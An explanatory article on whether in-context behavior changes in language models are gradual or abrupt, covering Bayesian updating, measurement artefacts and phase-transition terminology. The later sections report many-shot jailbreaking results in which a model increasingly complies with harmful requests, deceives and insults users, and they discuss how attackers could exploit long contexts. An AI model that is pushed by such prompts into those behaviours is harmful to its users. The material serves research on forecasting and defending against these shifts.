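# Are in-context behavioral shifts in language models gradual or abrupt?

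## What it means for behavior to change gradually or abruptly in context

An in-context behavioral shift is a change in how a language model responds that comes from the text in its context, not from any change to the model. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request at the start of a long prompt but grant the same request at the end, or it might open a conversation in a neutral voice and answer in character as a villain forty messages later. Published descriptions of these shifts range from gradual to sudden, partly because people use the word "abrupt" for different things.

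### Context, shots and turns

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model is given at each step, including the operator's instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the maximum length of text the model can take in at once. Because each generated token becomes part of the context, the model's earlier behavior influences what it does next.

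The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout. The model can still learn because its output depends on both the weights and the context. A model given the lines "sea: mer" and "bread: pain", followed by "dog:", will probably continue with "chien", even without an instruction to translate into French. Without the first two lines, the effect disappears. In-context learning means any change in behavior that the context alone causes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, where training adjusts the weights.

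A single set of weights produces the whole of an in-context curve, which distinguishes in-context shifts from two better-known kinds of sudden change. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey abrupt gains during a training run. In both cases, the weights differ from one end of the curve to the other.

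A shot is one worked example or example exchange placed in the context, such as each French word pair above, and N is the number of shots. In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, a shot is a short exchange in which a user asks whether a statement is something the model would say, followed by a yes or no answer that the experimenters wrote to match a particular personality. Many-shot prompts contain dozens to thousands of shots. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark in which models must work out an altered rule of arithmetic from examples, tested models with 0 to 512 shots. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved steadily and levelled off at around 32 shots. Llama3 8B, a much smaller model, improved moderately and then dropped sharply after 128, so performance doesn't always move in one direction as shots are added.

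A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the model. An experimenter usually writes all the shots in advance and makes them all support the same behavior, whereas turns arrive one at a time, the model writes half of them, and they may contain counter-evidence (context that supports the original behavior over the new one). Movement of behavior away from its starting point over a conversation is usually called drift.

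### Putting numbers on a behavior

The basic quantity is the probability that a model shows a given behavior. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 20 of 100 attempts, the estimated probability of "yes" is 0.2. Researchers with access to the model's output probabilities can often read this number directly instead of sampling. The prior is the probability of the behavior before the context supplies evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward.

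Log-odds express a probability p on another scale, as the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and log-odds of about −1.4. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Changes in small probabilities are easier to see on this scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as going from 50% to 91%.

The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a probability, by the formula 1/(1+e^(−z)) for log-odds z. Log-odds of −3 give 4.7%, and log-odds of +3 give 95.3%. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One extra unit of log-odds lifts a probability of 0.25% only to 0.67%, but it lifts 50% to 73%. Much of the apparent suddenness in this subject comes from that one property. (Why accumulating context should move log-odds smoothly in the first place is a matter for Bayesian theory.)

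Negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a response. A response with probability 0.01 has a negative log-likelihood of 4.6, and one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, so a lower value means a more likely response. Many-shot studies tend to report this measure because it often follows a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

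### Three meanings of "abrupt"

In one sense, a change in behavior can be called abrupt if the transition is narrow. The transition point, written N*, is the amount of context at which the new behavior reaches 50% probability. The transition width is the amount of context over which that probability rises from 10% to 90%. Bigelow and colleagues describe the typical many-shot curve as rising slowly at first, then rapidly around the transition point, then flattening near its maximum. Whether the rise counts as rapid depends on how the width compares with N*. A width of ten shots is half of N* if N* is 20, but only 1% if N* is 1,000. Relative width, the transition width divided by N*, is therefore more useful than the width alone.

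A different claim is that behavior changes abruptly within individual runs. Suppose that after 64 shots the new behavior has an average probability of 50% across 100 runs, each with its own selection of shots. The probability could be 50% in every run, or 1% in fifty runs and 99% in the other fifty. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at individual runs. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) describe the two possibilities theoretically in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. Under model averaging, the output blends all the hypotheses that might explain the context, weighted by their posteriors, so it shifts gradually. Under model selection, the output depends only on the most probable hypothesis, so behavior flips when one posterior overtakes another. The researchers suggest that smooth published curves may be averages over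 many hidden flips. An S-shaped average is compatible with either account.

"Abrupt" can also mean "without warning", in the sense that nothing measurable changes before the behavior does. Possible early signals include the log-odds of the new behavior while it is still rare, and the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe, a simple classifier that identifies a property from those activations, might detect a shift before it appears in the output. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, can then test whether the property affects behavior or merely accompanies it. Barez and colleagues stress that behavior and internals need not change at the same time or equally sharply; in training, a capability can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it has been forming for a long time. If something similar happens over context,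 the early signal has a lead time, which is the amount of context or number of turns between its detection and the failure.

These properties vary independently. If runs each flip at a different shot, their average will be a wide, gradual curve. A narrow transition may follow a long, steady rise in log-odds that is measurable before the transition.

### One change, several pictures

An invented series makes the effect of measurement concrete. Suppose a behavior starts with log-odds of −6.4 and every shot adds exactly 0.1. Nothing about the process is sudden, since shot 64 has the same effect on the log-odds as shot 3. (In real models each further shot tends to count for somewhat less.)

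| Shots | Log-odds | Probability | Negative log-likelihood | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.4 | 0.2% | 6.40 | no |
| 16 | −4.8 | 0.8% | 4.81 | no |
| 32 | −3.2 | 3.9% | 3.24 | no |
| 48 | −1.6 | 16.8% | 1.78 | no |
| 64 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | yes |
| 80 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 0.18 | yes |
| 96 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 0.04 | yes |
| 112 | 4.8 | 99.2% | 0.01 | yes |
| 128 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 0.00 | yes |

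Plotted against the number of shots, the log-odds form a straight line, so no shot count stands out. The probability follows a rounded S-curve, passing 10% at 42 shots and 90% at 86. The transition width is therefore 44 shots, about a third of the axis and 0.69 of N*, which most readers would call gradual.

The same change can look more abrupt on a different horizontal axis. Experimenters often test at 1, 2, 4, 8 shots and so on, and space those points evenly, which makes the axis logarithmic. The probabilities at the eight points from 1 to 128 are then 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 3.9%, 50% and 99.8%. The first six are near zero, and the change appears in the last two. The same 44 shots now take up about one doubling out of seven. A linear axis can instead make an early change look abrupt. A change between the first shot and the eighth fills three of the seven doublings, but only about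 a twentieth of a linear 128-shot axis, where it would look like a jump at the start.

The choice of vertical axis matters at least as much. Negative log-likelihood falls by half in the first 32 shots, while the probability is still below 4%, and has almost stopped moving by the time the behavior is common. A pass/fail score with a cut-off at 50% instead shows a single abrupt change, from zero at 63 shots to one at 64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through the general case, in which a cut-off turns a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale into a jump from 0 to 1. The position of the jump also depends on the cut-off. At 90%, the invented model would appear to change suddenly at 86 shots.

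Softer measures can have a similar effect. Suppose a grader counts the behavior as changed only when five independent answers all show it. The score is then the fifth power of the probability, or 3% at 64 shots and 82% at 96. The apparent transition point moves from 64 to 83 shots, and the width shrinks from 44 to 33. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size, using arithmetic problems in which every digit of the answer must be right. They also pointed to small samples. At 16 shots the invented behavior has a probability of 0.8%, so an experimenter who runs 50 trials will miss it about two times in three, and may well report a rate of zero.

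Their evidence is strong for the cases they examined. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under just two measures, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. But this doesn't show that every jump is an artefact of the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models at successive stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score. The tipping point remained under both. Neither result concerns change over context, but rescoring with a continuous measure is a useful test there too. A jump in a pass/fail score is weak evidence of an abrupt change in the model. The evidence would be much stronger if the log-odds also jumped, say from −5 to +5 between two neighboring shots.

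### "Phase transition", loosely and strictly

Researchers who study in-context change often call the steep part of the curve a "phase transition", a term from physics. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn the structure of an artificial network from a walk across it, fits accuracy with a smooth sigmoid over context length and labels the point where the log-odds cross zero the "phase transition inflection point". Barez and colleagues state that they use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming a discontinuity. This loose usage is harmless as long as readers don't infer a discontinuity from the term.

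"Phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines it as a discontinuity at a particular temperature in quantities such as the free energy, from which physicists derive a system's energy and entropy. The transition is first-order if the slope of the free energy is discontinuous at that temperature, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change is not. *Phase transitions and configuration space topology* gives water turning to vapor as the standard example of a first-order transition, and the loss of magnetism in many materials as that of a second-order one.

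No finite system meets this definition. Its free energy comes from a finite sum of smooth terms and is therefore smooth, so the discontinuity exists only in the limit of infinitely many particles. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) presents this argument as resting on widely applicable assumptions, not as a rigorous theorem, and some physicists and philosophers want a definition that covers finite systems. Hohm answers the objection that buckets of water do freeze by noting that a bucket holds about 10^25 molecules. Its free energy is smooth, but the change near 0°C is so sharp that it is effectively a discontinuity.

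For a language model, context length corresponds to temperature, the quantity an experimenter raises to produce the change. Claiming a phase transition in the strict sense also requires a counterpart to the number of particles. Zhao includes this requirement in a definition under which every finite curve is smooth and only the limiting curve changes sharply. To show a true phase transition over context, an experimenter would have to show that the relative width of the transition keeps shrinking toward zero as some other quantity, perhaps model size, increases. Adding more shots can't show this, because it only moves the model further along a curve whose steepness is already set.

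## How Bayesian updating predicts the shape of the curve

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. If a language model roughly follows it when responding to its context, the log-odds of the new behavior should move steadily as shots accumulate, so the probability of that behavior should trace an S-curve.

### A hidden concept behind the text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in-context learning is a by-product of training on coherent documents. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model can predict the next word more easily if it can tell from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography, so training on next-word prediction favors models that infer the kind of document. The paper calls the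 hidden property that shapes a whole document a "latent concept."

The paper's example prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt is an improbable text because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But it is far more probable under the biography concept than under most alternatives, and the Bayesian update depends only on these relative probabilities.

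In the formal version, the model's prediction is an average of each concept's prediction for the next word, weighted by that concept's posterior probability given the prompt. As examples are added, the posterior concentrates on the concept they share, and the average approaches that concept's prediction. Xie and colleagues showed this by comparing every rival concept with the true one. They wrote r for the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is negative when the true concept explains the examples better. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept is multiplied by e^(nr). With r = −0.5, ten examples leave 0.7% of the original relative weight and twenty leave 0.005%.

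The proof requires r to stay negative despite the awkward jumps between examples. Xie and colleagues' condition, which they call distinguishability, is that the information within an example that separates the true concept from a rival must outweigh the error that the jump introduces. Longer examples help because they carry more information and still have only one jump each. If the condition holds for every rival, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. The result doesn't give the number of examples at which behavior changes.

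The researchers tested the idea on GINC, an artificial language they built from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. They trained small models on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, and then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. It stayed flat for models trained on a single concept, which did not learn from context. Learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training. On this account, context selects among concepts the model learned in training, so the theory does not cover a shift toward something for which the model has no concept.

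Some of the results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although a simple tally of evidence would not depend on order. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format interferes at first. Their theory also assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later theorists relaxed several of the original assumptions.

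The Bayesian account does not require a model to contain an explicit list of concepts and their probabilities. Zhao describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that the model learns a rule that approximates the Bayesian answer once, during training, and then reuses it on each new prompt. "Belief" in this literature is therefore shorthand for a posterior probability that describes the model's behavior.

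### From Bayes' rule to an S-curve

Two concepts are enough to get the shape. Let c be the concept behind the new behavior, such as a villainous persona, and let c′ be its complement, the model's ordinary way of responding. Write x for the context. Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) = p(c) · p(x|c) / p(x)

where p(c) is the prior, p(x|c) is the probability of seeing this context if c is the right concept, and p(x) is the average of that probability over both concepts, weighted by their priors. The formula for p(c′|x) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

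p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better c accounts for the context than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log Bayes factor

If the shots are independent once the concept is known, the probability of the whole context is the product of the probabilities of the shots. The log Bayes factor is then a sum with one term per shot. When every shot contributes the same amount e, the posterior log-odds after N shots are the prior log-odds plus eN. The log-odds therefore change linearly with N, and the sigmoid converts them into a probability that follows an S-curve.

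Suppose the villain would answer "yes" to a type of question 90% of the time and the ordinary assistant 60% of the time. Each "yes" in the context has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. A prior of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, so the posterior passes 50% with the twelfth "yes". A "no" has a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which subtracts 1.39 and cancels more than three "yes" answers. The strength of counter-evidence therefore depends on how surprising it would be under the new concept, and one well-chosen shot can outweigh several ordinary ones.

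How the experimenter selects the shots matters for the same reason. Including only "yes" answers adds 0.41 per shot. If the experimenter instead samples the villain's answers at random, one in ten is a "no", and the average gain drops to 0.23. The transition then takes about 20 shots instead of 11 or 12, and individual runs vary around the average line.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measure the same per-item change in log-odds, which they call "weight of evidence". They find that current models' stated beliefs often shift too much in response to individual experimental results. Real updates can therefore differ in size from what Bayes' rule prescribes, even where log-odds are a useful way to track them.

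The S-curve also depends on having distinct alternatives. If the hidden quantity is continuous, Bayesian updating can produce a different shape. Zhao discusses regression, in which the posterior estimate starts at a prior mean of zero and moves toward the data, more slowly when the data are noisy. In the simplest case, after N observations the estimate has moved N/(N+λ) of the way to the observed average, where λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. With λ = 36, it moves a tenth of the way in 4 observations, half in 36 and nine-tenths in 324. Unlike an S-curve, this curve is steepest at the start. A model that gradually matches a user's sentence length might behave this way, and that would be just as consistent with Bayesian updating as a persona switch.

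### When each further shot counts for less

Bigelow and colleagues base their account of persona shifts on the two-concept derivation. They assume that each answer that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount, a rule that comes from research on how people learn categories. Every answer in their prompts matches the target persona, c, so the log-likelihood of c stays constant while that of c′ falls by the same amount with each shot. The evidence for c over c′ should therefore grow in direct proportion to the number of shots, N.

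Earlier many-shot studies had found power laws instead, in which each further shot helps less. To accommodate this, Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount factor N^(−α), which gives their central equation:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is a positive number that sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further shots lose force. With α = 0 the straight line returns. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first shot adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds 0.05. (The full equation has another term for steering, which is zero when nobody alters the activations. One intermediate equation in the paper has the wrong sign and would make the behavior rarer as shots accumulate; the final model has the form given here.)

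Setting the log-odds to zero gives the transition point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which applies when b is negative, meaning that the behavior starts below 50%.

The discount comes from a power law that Bigelow and colleagues assume, not from Bayes' rule. They assume that the negative log-likelihood of the nth example exceeds its eventual minimum by A/n^α, for some constant A. Summing this excess over N examples gives approximately A/(1−α) times N^(1−α). Dividing by the corresponding total for an ideal learner, which is proportional to N, leaves a constant times N^(−α). They choose b, γ and α to fit the model's measured behavior. An ideal Bayesian learner that saw independent, equally informative shots would have α = 0.

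The finished equation also doesn't match the power law assumed in deriving it. Under a power law with exponent 0.5 and a minimum of zero, the negative log-likelihood halves with every fourfold increase in shots. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the finished equation gives 4.0 at 4 shots, 2.1 at 16 and 0.13 at 64, so the value nearly halves at first and then falls much faster. The term N^(1−α) is best understood as a flexible description of diminishing returns, with one adjustable exponent.

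Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where N counted training steps instead of shots. That paper modeled a competition during training between memorizing the training tasks and generalizing to new ones. Because weight updates are inefficient, real training extracts less from each sample than an ideal learner would, so Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the number of samples with a smaller "effective number" proportional to N^(1−α). This rationale doesn't automatically carry over to prompts, because a model's weights don't change while it reads one. Wurgaft and colleagues suggested that future work might use their framework to explain transitions over context.

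There are other possible explanations for α. *Belief or Circuitry?*, which uses the same equation, attributes it to correlated observations. A hundred questions about manipulating people overlap heavily, so the last few add little information about the persona. Bayesian updating that properly accounted for this overlap would also give each new item less weight, though not necessarily according to a power law. The exponent may instead come from the statistics of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law with the length of the preceding text. That hypothesis concerns ordinary prose, and a prompt of repeated question-and-answer pairs may have different statistics.

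Forgetting would produce another kind of discount. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models it by raising the previous posterior to a power between 0 and 1 before each update, so that old evidence fades. For two concepts, this multiplies the existing log-odds by that power at every step. If the power is 0.9 and each shot adds 0.2, the log-odds level off at 2, and the probability never exceeds 88%. The prior fades too, so even a very low prior can't suppress the behavior for long. In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, the prior doesn't fade, and the log-odds grow without limit but more and more slowly. The order of the shots doesn't matter in their equation, but with forgetting, recent counter-evidence counts more than old.

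### What a low prior does to the curve

If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are b plus the square root of N, which makes the arithmetic easy. The table compares a behavior that starts out uncommon with one that starts out extremely rare.

| | b = −6 | b = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | about 1 in 400 | about 2 in a billion |
| Shots to reach 1% | 2 | 237 |
| Shots to reach 10% | 14 | 317 |
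| Shots to reach 50% (N*) | 36 | 400 |
| Shots to reach 90% | 67 | 493 |
| Transition width | 53 shots | 176 shots |
| Relative width | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The lower prior (b = −20) moves the transition point N* from 36 shots to 400. The transition then spans more shots, but relative to N* it is less than a third as wide. At N*, the probability rises by 2.1 percentage points per shot for b = −6 and by only 0.6 for b = −20, so someone reading the outputs shot by shot would see the rarer behavior arrive more gradually. On a chart scaled to the whole experiment, the same behavior would look much more abrupt because a long flat stretch comes before it. On a logarithmic axis, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 doublings of the number of shots for b = −6 and 0.6 for b = −20.

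In general, the relative width is approximately 4.4/((1−α)|b|), where |b| is the absolute value of the prior log-odds. The formula is exact for α = 0 and α = 0.5. A discount of α = 0.5 doubles the relative width, so Bayesian updating looks more gradual with diminishing returns than without them.

The formula does not include γ, the strength of the evidence. With α = 0.5, doubling γ cuts every shot count in the table to a quarter but does not change the relative widths. More persuasive examples therefore make the transition happen after fewer shots, but do not make it proportionally sharper. For a given α, a stronger prior against the behavior does make it proportionally sharper.

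In the Bayesian account, a "phase transition" in the strict sense would require |b| to grow. Every actual model has a finite prior and therefore a smooth curve, but a series of models with increasingly strong priors against a behavior would show increasingly sharp transitions in relative terms. Whether larger or more carefully trained models form such a series is an empirical question.

The equation doesn't explain the value of b. *Belief or Circuitry?* ties it to complexity, with a lower prior for a hypothesis that takes more bits to describe. Its two artificial networks each have 16 nodes, but the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so listing the connections takes 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. The complexity penalty fitted to Llama-3.1-8B was positive, so it took more evidence to shift the model to the grid than to the ring. For a persona or a harmful request, safety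 training is a more obvious source of a low prior than complexity.

The discount changes how much a lower prior delays the transition. A tenfold cut in the prior odds lowers b by 2.3. If evidence accumulates linearly, each such cut delays the transition by the same number of shots. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the cut raises N* from 36 to 69 when b starts at −6, a delay of 33 shots, and from 400 to 497 when b starts at −20, a delay of 97. If developers suppress a behavior by lowering its prior, each further tenfold cut would therefore add a longer delay than the last, but no finite cut would make the behavior unreachable given enough context.

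### The Bayesian scaling law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from Bayes' rule without assuming a power law. The derivation starts with M possible tasks, which correspond to concepts. Task m has a prior ρ_m and assigns probability P_m to a typical example from the prompt. All n examples are treated as identical, so each one multiplies the weight on task m by P_m, and after n examples the weight is proportional to ρ_m · P_m^n.

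The next example's probability is the average of the P_m under these weights. Multiplying each weight by P_m raises its exponent by one, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1:

p(next example) = Σ ρ_m · P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m · P_m^n

With no examples, the formula gives the prior-weighted average of the P_m. As n grows, the task with the largest P_m dominates both sums, so the prediction approaches that P_m.

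Real examples contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to data. They also simplify the tasks to two kinds, one matching the examples, with prior ρ⁺ and probability P⁺, and one standing for everything else, with ρ⁻ and P⁻. Some rearrangement then shows how closely the law resembles the earlier equation:

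p(next example) = P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻) × sigmoid[log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn · log(P⁺/P⁻)]

The expression in square brackets is the posterior log-odds. It starts at the prior log-odds and rises by K · log(P⁺/P⁻) per shot, as in the two-concept derivation. The surrounding terms add a floor at P⁻ and a ceiling at P⁺. For example, suppose P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2, K = 0.1 and the prior is 1%. Each shot then adds 0.14 to the log-odds, and the measured probability climbs from 21% toward 80%, passing 50% after 33 shots.

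The floor and ceiling allow the probability of a behavior to differ from the model's belief. Bigelow and colleagues equate the two, so a posterior of 99% for the persona means a 99% chance of the persona's answer. Under the law of Arora and colleagues, a model could be almost certain of the task and still produce the measured response only 40% of the time, because the task allows many responses. Such a behavior would have no transition point under the definition used for N*, even though the belief had switched. *Belief or Circuitry?* combines both approaches, with a floor, a ceiling and a discount.

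The Bayesian law from Arora and colleagues has no counterpart to α. Its coefficient K scales every shot equally, so evidence accumulates linearly with the number of shots. Once the matching task dominates, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, by a constant factor per shot, whereas under a power law it shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of shots doubles. At zero shots, the Bayesian law has a finite value set by the prior, while a simple power law has no finite value there.

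K is convenient, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Without it, the floor and ceiling would fix the slope. A behavior that rises from 20% to 80% would have to gain log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, per shot, and an experimenter could check whether it did. With K free, the same floor and ceiling are compatible with any slope. The theory also simplifies by assuming that all examples are identical, which is reasonable for an average over many prompts but rules out one unusually informative shot moving a particular run much further than the others.

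The law's parameters are interpretable. If training against a behavior only lowers ρ⁺, the S-curve moves to the right and keeps its slope and ceiling. If training also damages the model's knowledge of the behavior, P⁺ falls and the ceiling drops with it. These outcomes are very different for safety, and a fitted curve can help distinguish them. The fit is weaker evidence that Bayesian inference produces the curve, because rival formulas with no Bayesian derivation, including a sigmoid in the logarithm of the number of shots, fit real models about as well. Arora and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

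### How much warning the theory allows

In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the log-odds rise from the first shot, and they rise fastest at the beginning because of the discount. The shot that carries the probability past 50% follows the same pattern, adding slightly less evidence than the one before it. Bigelow and colleagues still caution that a model's behavior might change suddenly and dramatically once the context passes that threshold.

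When the prior is low, the probability stays close to zero for much of the rise in log-odds. In the b = −20 example, the log-odds have covered half the distance to zero by shot 100, a quarter of the way to N*, but the probability is only 0.005%, or about one in 22,000 sampled responses. By shot 200 the log-odds have covered 71% of the distance, and the behavior still appears in only about one in 350 responses. An alarm set to go off when the probability reaches 1% would do so at shot 237, 59% of the way to N*. In the b = −6 example, the same alarm would go off at shot 2.

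The lower prior still leaves more lead time in absolute terms, with 163 shots between 1% and 50% compared with 34. Those 163 shots take a long time to arrive if a person types each one as a message, but almost no time if an attacker pastes all 400 at once.

Someone who can read the model's output probabilities could try to forecast the transition. Suppose the log-odds are −15 at 25 shots and −10 at 100. With α = 0.5, these points lie on the b = −20 curve, which puts N* at 400. With α = 0, a straight line through the same points puts N* at 250. A forecaster who assumes diminishing returns where there are none would expect the change 150 shots too late. Two measurements can't determine α, since any α gives a curve that passes through both. A third measurement, taken well before the transition, would begin to narrow it down.

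Arora and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on small models they trained on GINC. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law's error, relative to the average probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for the sigmoid in the logarithm of shots. The Bayesian law lost this advantage when it had a separate probability for every pair of tasks. That version's error was 0.182, the highest of all, because the early points contain too little information to determine so many parameters.

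A floor on the response rate can hide the early movement. Suppose the ordinary assistant produces the measured response once in a thousand attempts, for reasons unrelated to the new concept. In the b = −20 example, the log-odds of the concept rise from −20 to −10 over the first 100 shots, but the log-odds of the response rise only from −6.91 to −6.86. The concept's contribution doesn't match the background rate until about shot 171. Before then, even exact output probabilities would show almost no change, although the posterior had been moving from the start.

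## Many-shot measurements: smooth power laws that can look like thresholds

On ordinary question-answering tasks, worked examples in the context usually improve a language model's answers, and each further example helps less than the one before. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured this on six benchmarks unrelated to safety: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. These cover logic puzzles, common misconceptions, trivia and everyday reasoning. The model was the pretrained one from which Anthropic built Claude 2.0, its 2023 chatbot. On all six benchmarks, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer followed a power law:

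negative log-likelihood = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the starting height, and K is the level the curve approaches but never crosses. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. It is not the discount exponent in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, although both describe diminishing returns. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line when K = 0 and levels off when K is above zero.

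Part of the smoothness comes from the method. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so one pass over a context with 100 examples yields 100 measurements, one for each answer. Measurements at neighboring shot counts share most of their questions, which removes much of the noise between them. Each plotted point also averages over many questions, which would hide any jumps in individual runs.

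### Unwanted behaviors follow the same curve

Anil and colleagues also measured behaviors that developers had trained their models to avoid, such as insulting users, agreeing with statements typical of psychopathy and complying with harmful requests. The same formula fit these results. The response rates alone look like a threshold, since Claude 2.0 almost never showed these behaviors at 5 shots and usually did at 256. The table shows the published rates for four categories of harmful requests, and its last column converts the deception rates into log-odds.

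| Shots | Lowest and highest rate, four categories | Deception | Log-odds, deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0–0.4% | 0.4% | −5.5 |
| 8 | 0.0–1.2% | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| 16 | 0.0–5.9% | 5.9% | −2.8 |
| 32 | 3.9–18.4% | 18.4% | −1.5 |
| 64 | 13.7–36.7% | 36.7% | −0.5 |
| 128 | 28.9–64.5% | 51.2% | 0.0 |
| 205 | 39.1–72.7% | 72.7% | 1.0 |

Each doubling of the number of shots raises the log-odds of deception by between 0.6 and 1.7, and no single doubling stands out. Deception seems absent at the lowest shot counts partly because of the sample size. Every rate is a multiple of 1/256, so a behavior with a true rate of one in a thousand would usually be measured as zero.

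The transition is also wide. Interpolating between the rows puts the deception rate at 10% after about 22 shots and 50% after about 120. It was still below 90% at 205 shots, so the relative width is at least 1.5. The insult rate rose over an even wider range, passing 50% at around 8 shots but 90% only at 256. Comparing only 5 shots with 256 would suggest a threshold that doesn't appear in the full series.

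The log-probabilities showed no abrupt change. They improved from the first few shots, while the model was still refusing almost every request. But they are hard to convert into response rates when the answers are long. The negative log-likelihood is a sum over every token of one specific answer, so it reaches the hundreds for harmful requests. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174). Most of that improbability reflects the many ways to word an answer, and a model can comply most of the time without ever producing the exact text that the researchers scored.

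### From a power law to an S-curve

For a yes-or-no question the conversion is simple, because a single token carries the answer. With K = 0, the probability is

p(n) = exp(−C · n^(−α))

and writing u for ln n turns this into exp(−C · e^(−αu)). That is a Gompertz curve, an S-shape named after Benjamin Gompertz, who introduced the underlying formula in 1825 to describe human mortality. The table uses C = 10 and α = 0.5.

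| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 53.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 73.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 85.5% |

The middle column halves at every row, while the right-hand column is near zero for the first two rows and then climbs. An experimenter who tested only at 5 and 256 shots would find 1% and 54%.

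Where the curve seems to rise sharply depends on the scale used for n, the number of shots. On a logarithmic scale, it is steepest at 100 shots, where the probability is 37% and doubling n adds about 13 percentage points. On a linear scale, it is steepest at 11 shots, where the probability is only 5%.

This S-curve is much wider than the ones from Bayes' rule. It reaches 10% at 19 shots, 50% at 208 and 90% only at about 9,000, so the relative width is 43. The top half is especially slow because the last traces of the old behavior fade as a power law. In general, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.45/α doublings of the number of shots. This number doesn't depend on C, so changing C moves the transition without making it proportionally sharper, whereas a lower prior in Bigelow and colleagues' equation does make it sharper.

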